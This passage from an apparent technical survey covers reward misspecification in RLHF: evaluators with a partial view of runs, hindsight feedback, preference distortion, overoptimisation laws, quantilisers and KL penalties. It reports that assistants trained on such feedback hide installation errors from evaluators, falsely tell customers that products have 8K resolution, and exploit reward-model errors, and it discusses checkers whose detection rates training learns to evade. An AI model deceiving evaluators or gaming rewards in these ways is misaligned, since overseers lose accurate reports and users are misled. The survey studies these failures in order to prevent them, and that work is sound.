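Suppose the developer knows the belief $B$. Instead of treating a choice as a verdict on the run, the developer can treat it as a verdict on what the evaluator thought had happened, and look for a return function that explains the choices on that basis. Lang and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 describes every return function $\tilde G$ that fits unlimited comparisons of this kind equally well:

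$$\tilde G=G+G'+c.$$

The constant $c$ is harmless, because it adds the same amount to every run. The other term, $G'$, can be any change to the returns that meets two conditions. It must average to zero under the evaluator's belief, whatever the evaluator sees, and it must come from assigning some reward to each situation, since returns are sums of such rewards. The set of these changes is the *ambiguity*, written in the paper as $\ker\mathbf B\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma$, where $\mathbf B$ averages returns under the belief and $\Gamma$ adds up rewards into returns.

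The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, and the true return is 11 in both cases. If the evaluator thinks the two cases equally likely, returns of 31 for success with errors suppressed and −9 for success without suppression also average to 11. No comparison can distinguish these returns from the true ones, but an assistant trained on them would suppress errors every time. The change can be any size, so the regret can be arbitrarily large. Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which a return function that fits the feedback leads to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF does.

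Their second example has no ambiguity. The assistant installs Python and then perhaps NumPy, a package for numerical work, and by default a successful NumPy installation leaves no trace in the log. The evaluator can't tell a quiet success from no attempt. However, the developer can work out the return from stopping after Python using other runs, whose logs have only one explanation. Given that return and the evaluator's belief about which of the two happened, the developer can find the value of a quiet success by subtraction. So whether a gap in the evaluator's view does lasting damage depends on what the developer can learn from the other observations.

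A real developer will know the evaluator's belief only approximately. Theorem 5.4 covers this case when the ambiguity is zero. If the assumed belief matrix is off by at most a small amount $\rho$, the inferred returns are off by at most $\rho$ times the size of the true returns times a factor that depends on the belief. This factor grows large as the belief comes close to hiding some difference in returns completely, so the theorem gives little protection when the ambiguity is only just zero.

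Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four small cases, with simulated evaluators whose beliefs the algorithm knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four. The corrected method found the best policy in three: two versions of the NumPy task, and the CUDA task with a 10% chance of success and 90% suspicion. In the fourth, the CUDA task with a 50% chance of success and 50% suspicion, it still chose a policy that hid errors. Both CUDA cases have non-zero ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the CUDA success to luck, so the theory accounts for only the two NumPy successes.

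The correction requires finding out what evaluators believe. Beliefs differ from person to person, and the method needs a probability for every run that could have produced each observation. A log that leaves only 20 yes-or-no facts open is consistent with more than a million possible runs, and nobody holds a separate belief about each. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations about a few features that matter for the reward. If the model of those beliefs is wrong, the original problem returns. The guarantee in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) holds only if the assumed model covers the evaluator's real beliefs, and the paper treats ordinary RLHF as a case where the model doesn't.

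### Paying for a full view of some runs

A developer can give evaluators more information instead of modelling their restricted view. An expert who reruns the installation and inspects the machine doesn't have to guess what happened, but this takes far longer than reading a log. If the budget allows only a few such judgements, the developer has to decide how many log-based judgements to collect alongside them.

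Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured this trade-off on yes-or-no questions about language and science, where guessing would be right half of the time. They trained a language model, Llama-3 8B, first on cheap, unreliable labels from a much smaller model and then on correct ones. They priced a correct label at \$1 and a cheap one at \$0.10, and searched for the best mixture at each budget.

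| Budget | Cheap labels in the best mixture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| \$17 | 100% | 60% |
| \$65 | 100% | 70% |
| \$257 | 90% | 77% |
| \$1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| \$4,097 | 0% | 87% |

With a budget of \$257, nine in ten labels were cheap, and at these prices about half of the money went on correct labels. With \$1,025, only about 4% of the money went on cheap labels. Larger models seem to need fewer labels of any kind. On a benchmark of exam questions, between 256 and 1,024 correct labels brought out most of the knowledge in a 70-billion-parameter model, but did not reliably do so for an 8-billion-parameter model. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence. If the pattern holds for the much stronger models released since, it favours buying a few careful labels.

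The mixture is less certain to work when evaluators see only the log. A small model's mistakes are partly random, so a stronger model can learn not to repeat them. Evaluators who can't see discarded errors all make the same mistake, so the stronger model would learn that mistake from their cheap labels, and the full-view labels would have to correct it. The best mixture at \$257 contains about 135 correct labels. If the assistant hides a failure in 1% of its runs and the developer picks runs at random, there is a one-in-four chance that none of the 135 shows a hidden failure.

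Choosing which runs to inspect might help, but picking those where the model is least certain may work badly. Mallen and Belrose used the correct labels on the questions where the model was least certain after the first stage, which raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of \$257 and made no difference at the other budgets. A model that has learned from consistently fooled evaluators may be confident where it is wrong, and this rule would then miss its errors. Full-view checks would do more good on runs where the assistant had an opportunity to hide something, such as those with a silent log.

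### Judging after the consequences are known

Evaluators can't see some facts because they haven't happened yet. A customer who rates a shopping assistant straight after a conversation is relying on a prediction of how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant's answers shape that prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed showing evaluators the outcome before asking for their judgement. Since real outcomes can be slow or harmful, the researchers simulate them. After a simulated customer decides what to buy, a language model generates what the customer later finds out. The evaluator sees this before comparing two conversations.

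The method relies on withholding the assistant's claims about the product from the model that simulates the outcome, so the assistant can't improve the simulated result by misleading the customer. The simulation may still be wrong, but its errors don't depend on the assistant's answer.

In the main experiment, the assistant could see the features and prices of three products while the customer could not. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought something without the feature they needed scored −1. Any other customer's score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price they paid. Llama-3.1-70B played both the customer and the judge, and each task had 10,000 training comparisons. When the judge rated conversations immediately, satisfaction rose throughout training while the true score fell below zero. In one case, the assistant trained on these ratings told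 a customer that two products had 8K resolution when none did, while the version trained with hindsight told the truth.

Liang and colleagues then tried both versions of an assistant on 200 people. Immediate ratings hardly differed, at 3.74 out of 5 for ordinary feedback and 3.69 for hindsight feedback, so a company relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the hindsight version. But that version did better on the other measures. After the buyers learned whether the product met their needs, its average rating was 3.71, compared with 2.65 for the ordinary version. Its true score averaged 0.43, compared with −0.16, and its regret rate, based on whether buyers then chose to return the product, was 23%, compared with 64%.

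These differences are large, but hindsight is easy in a shop, where one look at a table shows whether a television has 8K resolution. The effects of the college chatbot's advice emerge over years of study, work and repayments. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations. If a simulation left out debt, the evaluator wouldn't see it either, even if the developer carefully kept the simulation separate from the chatbot's answers. In the study with people, those who bought nothing received no further information, so their second ratings couldn't reflect whether the assistant had talked them out of buying a suitable product.

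### Giving the evaluator an assistant

Simulated hindsight is one form of AI-assisted evaluation, because a model supplies facts that the evaluator lacks. In other forms, a model points out flaws in the work, or two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Mallen and Belrose cite experiments from 2024 in which an artificially handicapped judge made better decisions when the debating models were more persuasive. Lang and colleagues suggest letting evaluators question the policy itself about what happened. This removes the need to model the evaluator's beliefs, but it requires a reliable way to extract the policy's beliefs and express them in human terms, which they describe as an unsolved problem.

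The CUDA example gives an idea of how accurate a checking program has to be. Suppose the checker flags 90% of hidden failures and never raises a false alarm, and the evaluator knows this. If the evaluator would otherwise have seen a 50% chance that a silent log hides a failure, that chance falls to 9% when the checker raises no flag. The evaluator then values an unflagged silent log at 0.45. A hidden failure is valued at −4.45 on average, because the checker usually exposes it, and this is worse than the −4 for failing openly. The assistant then behaves correctly in all four cases in the table above. The checker removes overjustification as well as deception, because the absence of a flag reassures the evaluator when the assistant has nothing to hide.

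That calculation assumes that the 90% rate survives training, which is doubtful because training rewards whatever the checker misses. If the assistant finds another way of hiding failures that the checker catches only half the time, and the evaluator still trusts the old rate, the evaluator values a hidden failure at about −2.3 and concealment becomes advantageous again. Such a checker therefore needs to be tested on the trained policy's behaviour as well as on the examples its designers had in mind.

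### What comparisons hide about people

Even when evaluators see everything, their feedback can leave out how much is at stake for them, as it did for the customers in the Pell Grant example. Suppose 60% of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, although its average value is 0.6 and B's is 4. Now suppose the minority values B at only 1. B's average is then 0.4, so A is the better answer, but the comparisons come out the same, and collecting more of them would not tell the two situations apart.

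Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, for any algorithm that learns a single score from unlimited comparisons, there is some population for which the score ranks answers differently from their average value. They also show that standard preference learning can get the order wrong even when the answer with the higher average wins every head-to-head vote, because it ranks answers by Borda count, which depends on each answer's margins against all the others. It does recover the right order if people's departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every answer (with some mild conditions on the pattern's shape). Careless clicking may fit that condition, but income doesn't fit it well, because it affects answers about grants and hardly any others.

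Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign to the developer that some unrecorded factor is affecting the judgements. They tried the method on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the model information about which criterion each rater had used. The text could explain 53% of the variation in value for the mixed data, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone.

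They also measured how often the reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. An ordinary reward model did so 25% of the time. One version of the new method cut this to 13% by scoring each answer near the bottom of its range, though its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Without that cautious scoring, the same version did worse than the ordinary model, at 32%. The wider range was therefore useful only with a rule for handling disagreement. The method also can't recover the size of the minority's stake in the A and B example, because it learns from the same comparisons.

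Asking people to rate answers on a common scale would show how strongly they prefer one answer to another, which comparisons leave out. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a score to these ratings by least squares gives the average value, even when the raters' circumstances aren't recorded. But they caution that serving people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Raters can also easily exaggerate, although comparisons don't prevent strategic answers either, since under a Borda count people can sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

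### How large the loss can be

Those results assume that people always choose the answer they prefer. Real choices are noisy, and the noise carries some information about how much people care. If each user in the A and B example followed the Bradley–Terry rule, A would win about 55% of the comparisons when the minority's stake was 1, but 44% when it was 10. This signal fades as the stakes grow, and raising the minority's stake from 10 to 100 would change A's share by less than 0.002 percentage points.

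Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much value this can lose. They put every user's values between 0 and 1 and let $\beta$ measure how sharply choices respond to them, so that a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta})$. The *distortion* of a training method is the best achievable average value divided by the average value that the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half of what they could have had. When each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

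$$D(\beta)=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

even with infinitely many users, once there are many possible answers.

At $\beta=5$, a population comes close to this bound if about 2.5% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. When two answers differ in value by 0.01, a user's probability of choosing the one they prefer is about 1.25 percentage points above even, and when they differ by 1, it is about 49 points above. The difference in value is a hundred times as large, but the shift is only about 39 times as large. The majority also has about 39 times as many users as the minority, so the two groups cancel out and every comparison comes out even. The special answer has an average value of about 0.025 and each of the others about 0.01, but a developer who sees only even splits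 has to guess which of the many answers is special.

Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF without a penalty or limit on moving away from the base policy has a distortion of at most $D(\beta)^2$. They also prove that for large $\beta$ this distortion is at least about $\beta$, which is twice the unavoidable minimum.

| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion no method can avoid | Upper bound for RLHF |
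|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

A limit on the KL divergence from the base policy can make RLHF much worse. In one construction, a large majority values answer $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.1 and $b$ at 0, while a tiny minority values only $b$, at 1. Take $\beta=10$ and a minority of one user in 5,000. Answer $b$ then beats $c$ slightly more often than $a$ does (2.5 times in 10,000 compared with 2.2), because the minority almost always prefers $b$ to $c$. If nearly all of the comparisons involve $c$, the reward model scores $b$ above $a$. Suppose the base policy splits its answers between $a$ and $b$ and practically never gives $c$. The limit then stops RLHF from moving the policy to $c$ but lets it replace every $a$ with $b$, which lowers the average value of those answers from 0.1 to 0.0002. Gölz and colleagues show that such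 losses can grow exponentially with $\beta$. The construction depends on comparing answers that the base policy doesn't give, and they leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the base policy itself.

*Nash learning from human feedback*, a different training method, avoids this because it doesn't fit scores. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other policy within the permitted distance. Those policies include the one with the highest average value, and a policy that at least ties with it can't have a much lower average value. The resulting distortion is exactly $D(\beta)$, the best possible, for any base policy and any KL limit.

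At $\beta=5$, even that guarantees only about 39% of the best attainable average value. The base policy may already achieve more, so a bound on distortion doesn't guarantee a result at least as good as the base policy's.

### Keeping track of who answered

The lower bound on distortion applies to every method only when each user makes a single comparison. With two or more from each user, it still applies to RLHF, Nash learning and many other voting rules, but Gölz and colleagues note that a more elaborate method might use the pattern within one person's answers. In the population described above, the devoted 2.5% pick the special answer nearly every time and everyone else picks it about half the time, so one choice reveals very little about a user. But if a user's choices are independent, someone who picks the special answer ten times out of ten is very probably one of the devoted few. Anonymous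 comparisons can't reveal this pattern. With many repeated comparisons from one person, the Bradley–Terry rule would recover that person's values up to a constant. Researchers are still studying how many repeats a reliable ranking needs when users differ, for example in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026).

Recording which group each person belongs to is less demanding than tracking individuals, and early results are encouraging. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) simulated comparisons from real ratings of coffees and text completions, and measured the distortion for the worst-off group. At $\beta=4$, a method that used the group labels and chose which comparisons to request reached 1.09 on the coffees and 1.06 on the completions. The same method without the labels reached 1.23 and 1.32, and Nash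 learning reached 1.27 and 1.32. These values are all much lower than 2.07, the theoretical worst case for a population's average at that noise level, which suggests that real ratings produce less distortion than the constructed examples. The group labels were less useful when choices were very noisy. In the noisiest coffee tests, a version that used a fixed set of comparisons did slightly worse than a uniform baseline.

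Once the groups are known, the developer still has to decide how to combine their interests, and comparison data limits the options. Comparisons determine each group's values only up to a constant, since adding 10 to the value a group places on every answer changes none of its choices. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that a weighted sum of the groups' values is the only combination that gives the same best policy whatever the constants are. Suppose one group values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, another values A at 0 and B at 2, and the developer wants the answer with the higher minimum value across the two groups. Adding 10 to the first group's values makes B the right choice, with a minimum of 2 compared with 0 for A. Adding 10 to the second group's values instead makes A the right choice, with a minimum of 1 compared with 0 for B. A developer who wants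 to protect the worst-off group therefore needs a common reference point, such as how well each group fares without the chatbot, which comparisons between the chatbot's answers don't provide.

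## Limiting how hard the proxy is optimised

Better feedback costs money and still leaves gaps, so a developer will usually also want to limit how hard the system optimises the proxy. Without collecting new feedback, the developer can stop training early, return the highest-scoring of a fixed number of answers, choose at random from the top fraction of answers, or subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the base policy. Each method keeps the new policy close to the base policy in some sense. They differ most in how they treat an answer that is very rare under the base policy and that the reward model badly overrates.

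### Stopping near the peak

To stop training at the right time, a developer needs to know how the true reward changes as optimisation goes on. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores, the *gold reward*, as the true objective. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's choices between pairs of answers, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. The gold reward rose above its starting value by about

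$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its data, and they differ between best-of-n and reinforcement learning (RL). Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results for $n$ up to 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000.

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. With best-of-n, the gain is largest at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and disappears at $d=\alpha/\beta$, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. With RL, the gain disappears at $e^2\approx7.4$ times the divergence at the peak. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, for example, best-of-6 gains 0.50, best-of-16 gains 0.44, and best-of-148 gains nothing, so moderately misjudging $n$ loses little of the gain. In the RL experiments without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square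 of the number of training steps. If that pattern holds, a run that peaks after 1,000 steps will be back at its starting reward after about 2,700.

Early stopping needs almost no extra computing, but the proxy keeps rising after the gold reward peaks, so developers have to check several stages of the training run with a trusted evaluation. They can't reuse a stopping point from another method, because RL needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. The gold reward is also only a model's score. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what people want, so a run that stops at the peak of the gold reward may still have gone too far for its users.

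Later experiments found similar curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the RL formula to DPO and related methods, which train no separate reward model, and measured quality by GPT-4's judgements. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fit about as well as the formula, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain.

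Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested best-of-n on tasks where the true reward is whether an answer is correct. They drew up to 512 answers to each school maths problem from a model with 3 billion parameters and kept the answer that a reward model scored highest. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, drawing more answers lowered accuracy from 17.3% to 1.7%.

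### How much optimisation the data can support

Presumably a reward model trained on more comparisons can withstand more optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model. The true rewards of all possible answers are independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the base policy chooses among them without regard to reward. The developer has $M$ comparisons and keeps the KL divergence below a budget $K$. If a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given question, the average gain in true reward over the base policy is at most

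$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, applies even to a developer who knows every true reward. The second arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, the developer knows nothing useful about any others, and the highest of $N$ normal draws grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. Raising the KL budget much above $\ln(2pM)$ therefore brings no further gain. Each doubling of the data raises the useful budget by only $\ln 2$, or about 0.7 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

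In the theory, a larger budget doesn't help, but it does no harm either. The proxy in the proof is the average true reward given the comparisons, so optimising for high scores can't lower the true reward. Ordinary reward models lack this property, so too large a budget can do harm.

The theory also shows when best-of-n is close to the best possible method. To approach the bound, Aouad and colleagues draw about $e^K$ of the answers in the comparison data and keep the one that ranks highest, which is nearly best-of-n. Best-of-100 has a KL divergence of 3.62, for which the bound is $2.69\sigma$. The highest of 100 normal draws averages $2.51\sigma$. If the true rewards are normal and the ranking is accurate, a more elaborate method with the same divergence could improve on best-of-100 by at most 7%.

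Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found the best $n$ for each proxy, up to 8,192. The highest gold reward rose almost exactly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy, hardly more than the 99.0% explained by plain $\ln M$, but the square root fits the larger proxies better. Under either formula, doubling an already large dataset adds little. The experiments didn't involve human judgements or train any policy, and they tested how the peak reward depends on the data, not the rule for setting the KL budget.

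### Capping how much likelier an answer can become

A KL budget limits an average. A stricter approach is the cap described earlier, which lets no answer become more than $k$ times as likely as under the base policy. For any harm $h(y)$ that is never negative, the limit on expected harm follows in one line:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[h]=\sum_y\hat\pi(y)h(y)\le\sum_y k\,\pi_0(y)h(y)=k\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[h].$$

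Best-of-n meets this condition with $k=n$. An answer can be selected only if it is among the $n$ draws, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times its chance in a single draw. The argument doesn't depend on the scores, so it holds however wrong the reward model is.

A *quantiliser* uses the same allowance differently. It ranks the base policy's answers by score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to their base probabilities. Each answer in that fraction becomes $1/q$ times as likely, and the rest are never chosen. Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the method in a 2016 paper. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. To quantilise with $q=1/16$, a developer can draw 1,600 answers and send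 a random one of the top 100. If the score that marks the top sixteenth is already known, the developer can instead keep drawing until an answer beats it, which takes 16 draws on average.

Suppose that scores are continuous, so there are no ties. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer that beats a share $u$ of the others by $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging over $u$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n},\qquad \chi^2=\frac{n^2}{2n-1}-1.$$

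For a quantiliser, $\mathrm{KL}=\ln(1/q)$ and $\chi^2=1/q-1$. The table compares the two at $k=16$ with a policy trained under a KL penalty weighted to give the same KL divergence as the quantiliser. The last column assumes that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Method | Largest rise in any answer's probability | KL | Chi-squared | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
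| Best-of-16 | 16 times | 1.84 | 7.26 | 1.77 |
| Quantiliser on the top sixteenth | 16 times | 2.77 | 15 | 1.97 |
| KL penalty | No limit | 2.77 | 255 | 2.35 |

The quantiliser makes every answer in the top-scoring sixteenth 16 times as likely, while best-of-16 does so only for the very highest-scoring answers. The quantiliser therefore achieves a higher proxy score under the same cap, although a higher score is useful only if the proxy deserves some trust. The penalised policy scores highest because it has no cap on how much it can favour the most extreme answers.

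The difference matters most for rare disasters. Suppose the base policy invents a grant deadline in one answer in 10,000. With best-of-16 or the quantiliser, the rate can't exceed 0.16%. A policy whose KL divergence from the base policy is 2.77 could invent a deadline in up to 37% of its answers.

For an agent that takes many actions, the cap has to apply to the whole sequence of actions, because a quantiliser that doubles the probability of some actions at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence 1,024 times as likely.

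### How many answers to draw

Drawing more answers raises the chance of finding a good one, but also the chance that the reward model overrates a bad one. Suppose the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base policy's answers is 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. By the bound from Tang and colleagues in the opening section, its average error on the winning answers is at most 0.05 times $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, or 0.14 for best-of-16 and 0.28 for best-of-64. If 5% of the base policy's answers are good, the chance of drawing none of them is 44% with 16 draws and 4% with 64. A number of draws between 16 and 64 is probably reasonable.

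If only one answer in 1,000 is good, a developer needs about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding one. The error bound is then 1.9, larger than the whole scale. Best-of-n therefore works well when the base policy gives good answers fairly often, but offers little assurance when it rarely does. Yu and colleagues report that Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2025 that limits how far the selection moves from the base policy, and proved that its results don't get worse as the number of draws grows. In practice it struggled to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$, but a developer who doesn't know the right $n$ may still prefer it.

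### What a quantiliser guarantees

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, restates Taylor's theorems and asks when they apply. Suppose the true reward is the proxy minus a hidden cost that is never negative, and the hidden cost averages at most $c$ under the base policy. Since the cap applies to the hidden cost, the quantiliser's average true reward is at least

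$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\hat r]-\frac{c}{q},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q[\hat r]$ is its average score. A developer who knows nothing else about the hidden cost can't get a better guarantee from any other policy whose largest rise in an answer's probability is also $1/q$ times. The best guarantee available therefore comes from a quantiliser with a well-chosen $q$.

With normal scores (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and $c=0.05$, the guarantee depends on $q$ as follows:

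| Fraction $q$ | Average score | Highest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the base policy) | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 1/4 | 1.27 | 0.20 | 1.07 |
| 1/10 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 1/16 | 1.97 | 0.80 | 1.17 |
| 1/100 | 2.67 | 5.00 | −2.33 |

As $q$ shrinks, the score rises slowly, while the possible hidden cost grows in proportion to $1/q$. The best guarantee here comes from a $q$ of about one tenth. To choose $q$, the developer needs an upper limit on the base policy's hidden cost. The forum post *When to use quantilization* argues that assuming such a limit is reasonable because people may forget to mention some failures when they write a reward, but shouldn't forget the ones they often commit themselves.

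The guarantee is weaker the more often the base policy misleads students. If the base policy misleads 5% of them, a cap of 16 allows a rate of up to 80%, and if it misleads 7%, the cap doesn't limit the rate at all. As in the earlier deadline example, the cap also limits rare good answers as well as rare bad ones.

Carey also found cases where quantilising isn't the best choice. If the proxy can overrate an action by no more than a known amount but can underrate it by any amount, either pure imitation of the base policy or full optimisation has the best guarantee. If the error has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee. Even a hidden benefit of limited size weakens the quantiliser's bound, because benefits from the actions the quantiliser discards can offset larger harms from the actions it keeps when the base policy's average is calculated.

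In Carey's experiments, quantilisers trained on human demonstrations did better than the maximiser in each of three simple games where maximising the proxy led to bad play. However, they clearly beat plain imitation only in a hopping-robot task, at $q=0.01$. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including video pinball, the only game to which the guarantee applied. Carey notes that the theory assumes exact access to the base distribution, whereas his quantilisers approximated the chosen fraction from a few hundred to a few thousand recorded games.

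### KL penalties and extreme errors

Most RLHF systems use a KL penalty instead of a cap. If $\beta$ is now the weight of the penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's base probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and rescales, as in the earlier deadline example. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as a Bayesian update, with the base policy as the prior and the score as the evidence. If all scores lie within a range $B$, no answer can become more than $e^{B/\beta}$ times as likely, so the penalty implies a cap, though usually a loose one. With $B=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the cap is about 22,000, and guaranteeing a cap of 16 would require a weight of at least 0.36. In their RL experiments, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. Training settled sooner, but the gold reward at a given KL divergence didn't improve.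 They warn that this may be sensitive to the training settings.

If scores have no practical upper limit, the penalty may fail altogether. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as the true value $V$ plus an error $X$. The error is *heavy-tailed* if its probability of exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, so that $e^{at}P(X>t)\to\infty$ for every $a>0$. They prove that if the error makes the base policy's scores heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true value is light-tailed, a policy with a KL divergence close to zero also has nearly the same average true value as the base policy. Kwa and colleagues use the term *catastrophic Goodhart* for this combination of a much higher score and almost no gain in true value.

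One way to construct such a policy is to raise the probability of scoring above a very high threshold $t$ to $c/t$. These rare answers add at least $c$ to the average score, because each scores more than $t$. The KL divergence is at most roughly $(c/t)\ln(1/P(X>t))$. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ rises.

Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ for $t\ge1$. Suppose also that the new policy raises that probability to $5/t$ without changing the relative frequencies on each side of the threshold $t$.

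| Threshold | Probability under the base policy | Probability under the new policy | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 5% | 0.49 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.5% | 0.07 | 25,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in $10^{18}$ | 0.0005% | 0.0001 | 25,000,000 |

In each case the average error rises by at least about 5. At a threshold of 1,000, the new policy behaves as before 99.5% of the time, so measuring only KL divergence would show almost no change. Chi-squared grows as the policy becomes more extreme, which is one reason to penalise it instead. Capping it at 16 would keep the probability of exceeding 1,000 below 16 in a billion.

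### When the tails are light

Kwa and colleagues also prove a reassuring result. If the error and the true value are both light-tailed, the error is independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the average true value without limit. (They also require the scores to be continuous.)

The independence assumption can't be weakened to require only that the error average zero at every level of true value. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true value is normal with variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 4 when the true value is between −1 and 1 but zero otherwise. This error is light-tailed and meets the weaker condition, but the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre answers with a large error. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore brings the average true value back to where it started.

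To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and, for the larger model, 16,000 answers from a chat model. The scores for the chat model's answers looked roughly normally distributed, but the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with very high scores. The best one was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats, and the policy's average score would rise by less than 0.03. The construction in the table therefore seems useless for these two models.

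This evidence has gaps. Kwa and colleagues measured scores, not errors, though light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors. If the probability of an error larger than $t$ followed $t^{-3}$ throughout, the largest error in 16,000 answers would typically be around 25 or 30, which would be easy to see. A heavy tail that begins only among one-in-a-million answers would probably not show up. The direct search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings. Rewards from outside a language model may behave differently. For example, financial returns are heavy-tailed, and clipping them would teach a trading agent to ignore very large losses.

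Light tails wouldn't remove the problem, because errors in reward models probably do depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues think this explains why the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments even though reward models appear to have light tails. However, they prove only that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, not that training finds them. A policy that produces an extreme error only once in a billion answers is unlikely to learn to produce it more often. Under an ordinary KL penalty, they expect that the score and the divergence would more likely both grow large, which would allow the true value to rise. They are more worried about a fixed KL limit, because a policy near its limit can raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme and neglecting the quality of its other answers.

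### When the base policy imitates someone trustworthy

A base policy usually learns to predict human text, so it only approximates the people whose behaviour the developer trusts. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this can make a KL limit much weaker than it looks. Suppose a careful adviser never invents a deadline, but a model that imitates the adviser invents one with probability 1 in 10,000. The imitation is excellent by the usual measure. But a policy that invents deadlines 10% of the time has a KL divergence of only about 0.60 nats from the imitator, even though its divergence from the adviser is infinite.

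Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the adviser's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones. One explanation is that the adviser acts normally until some unprecedented event and then maximises the proxy. The data can't contradict this, because the event has never happened. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, this explanation keeps at least about a millionth of the weight of the correct one. An agent can then maximise the proxy after the event with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats, however long the behaviour lasts. More data would help only by making the simplest unprecedented event more complicated, and they prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

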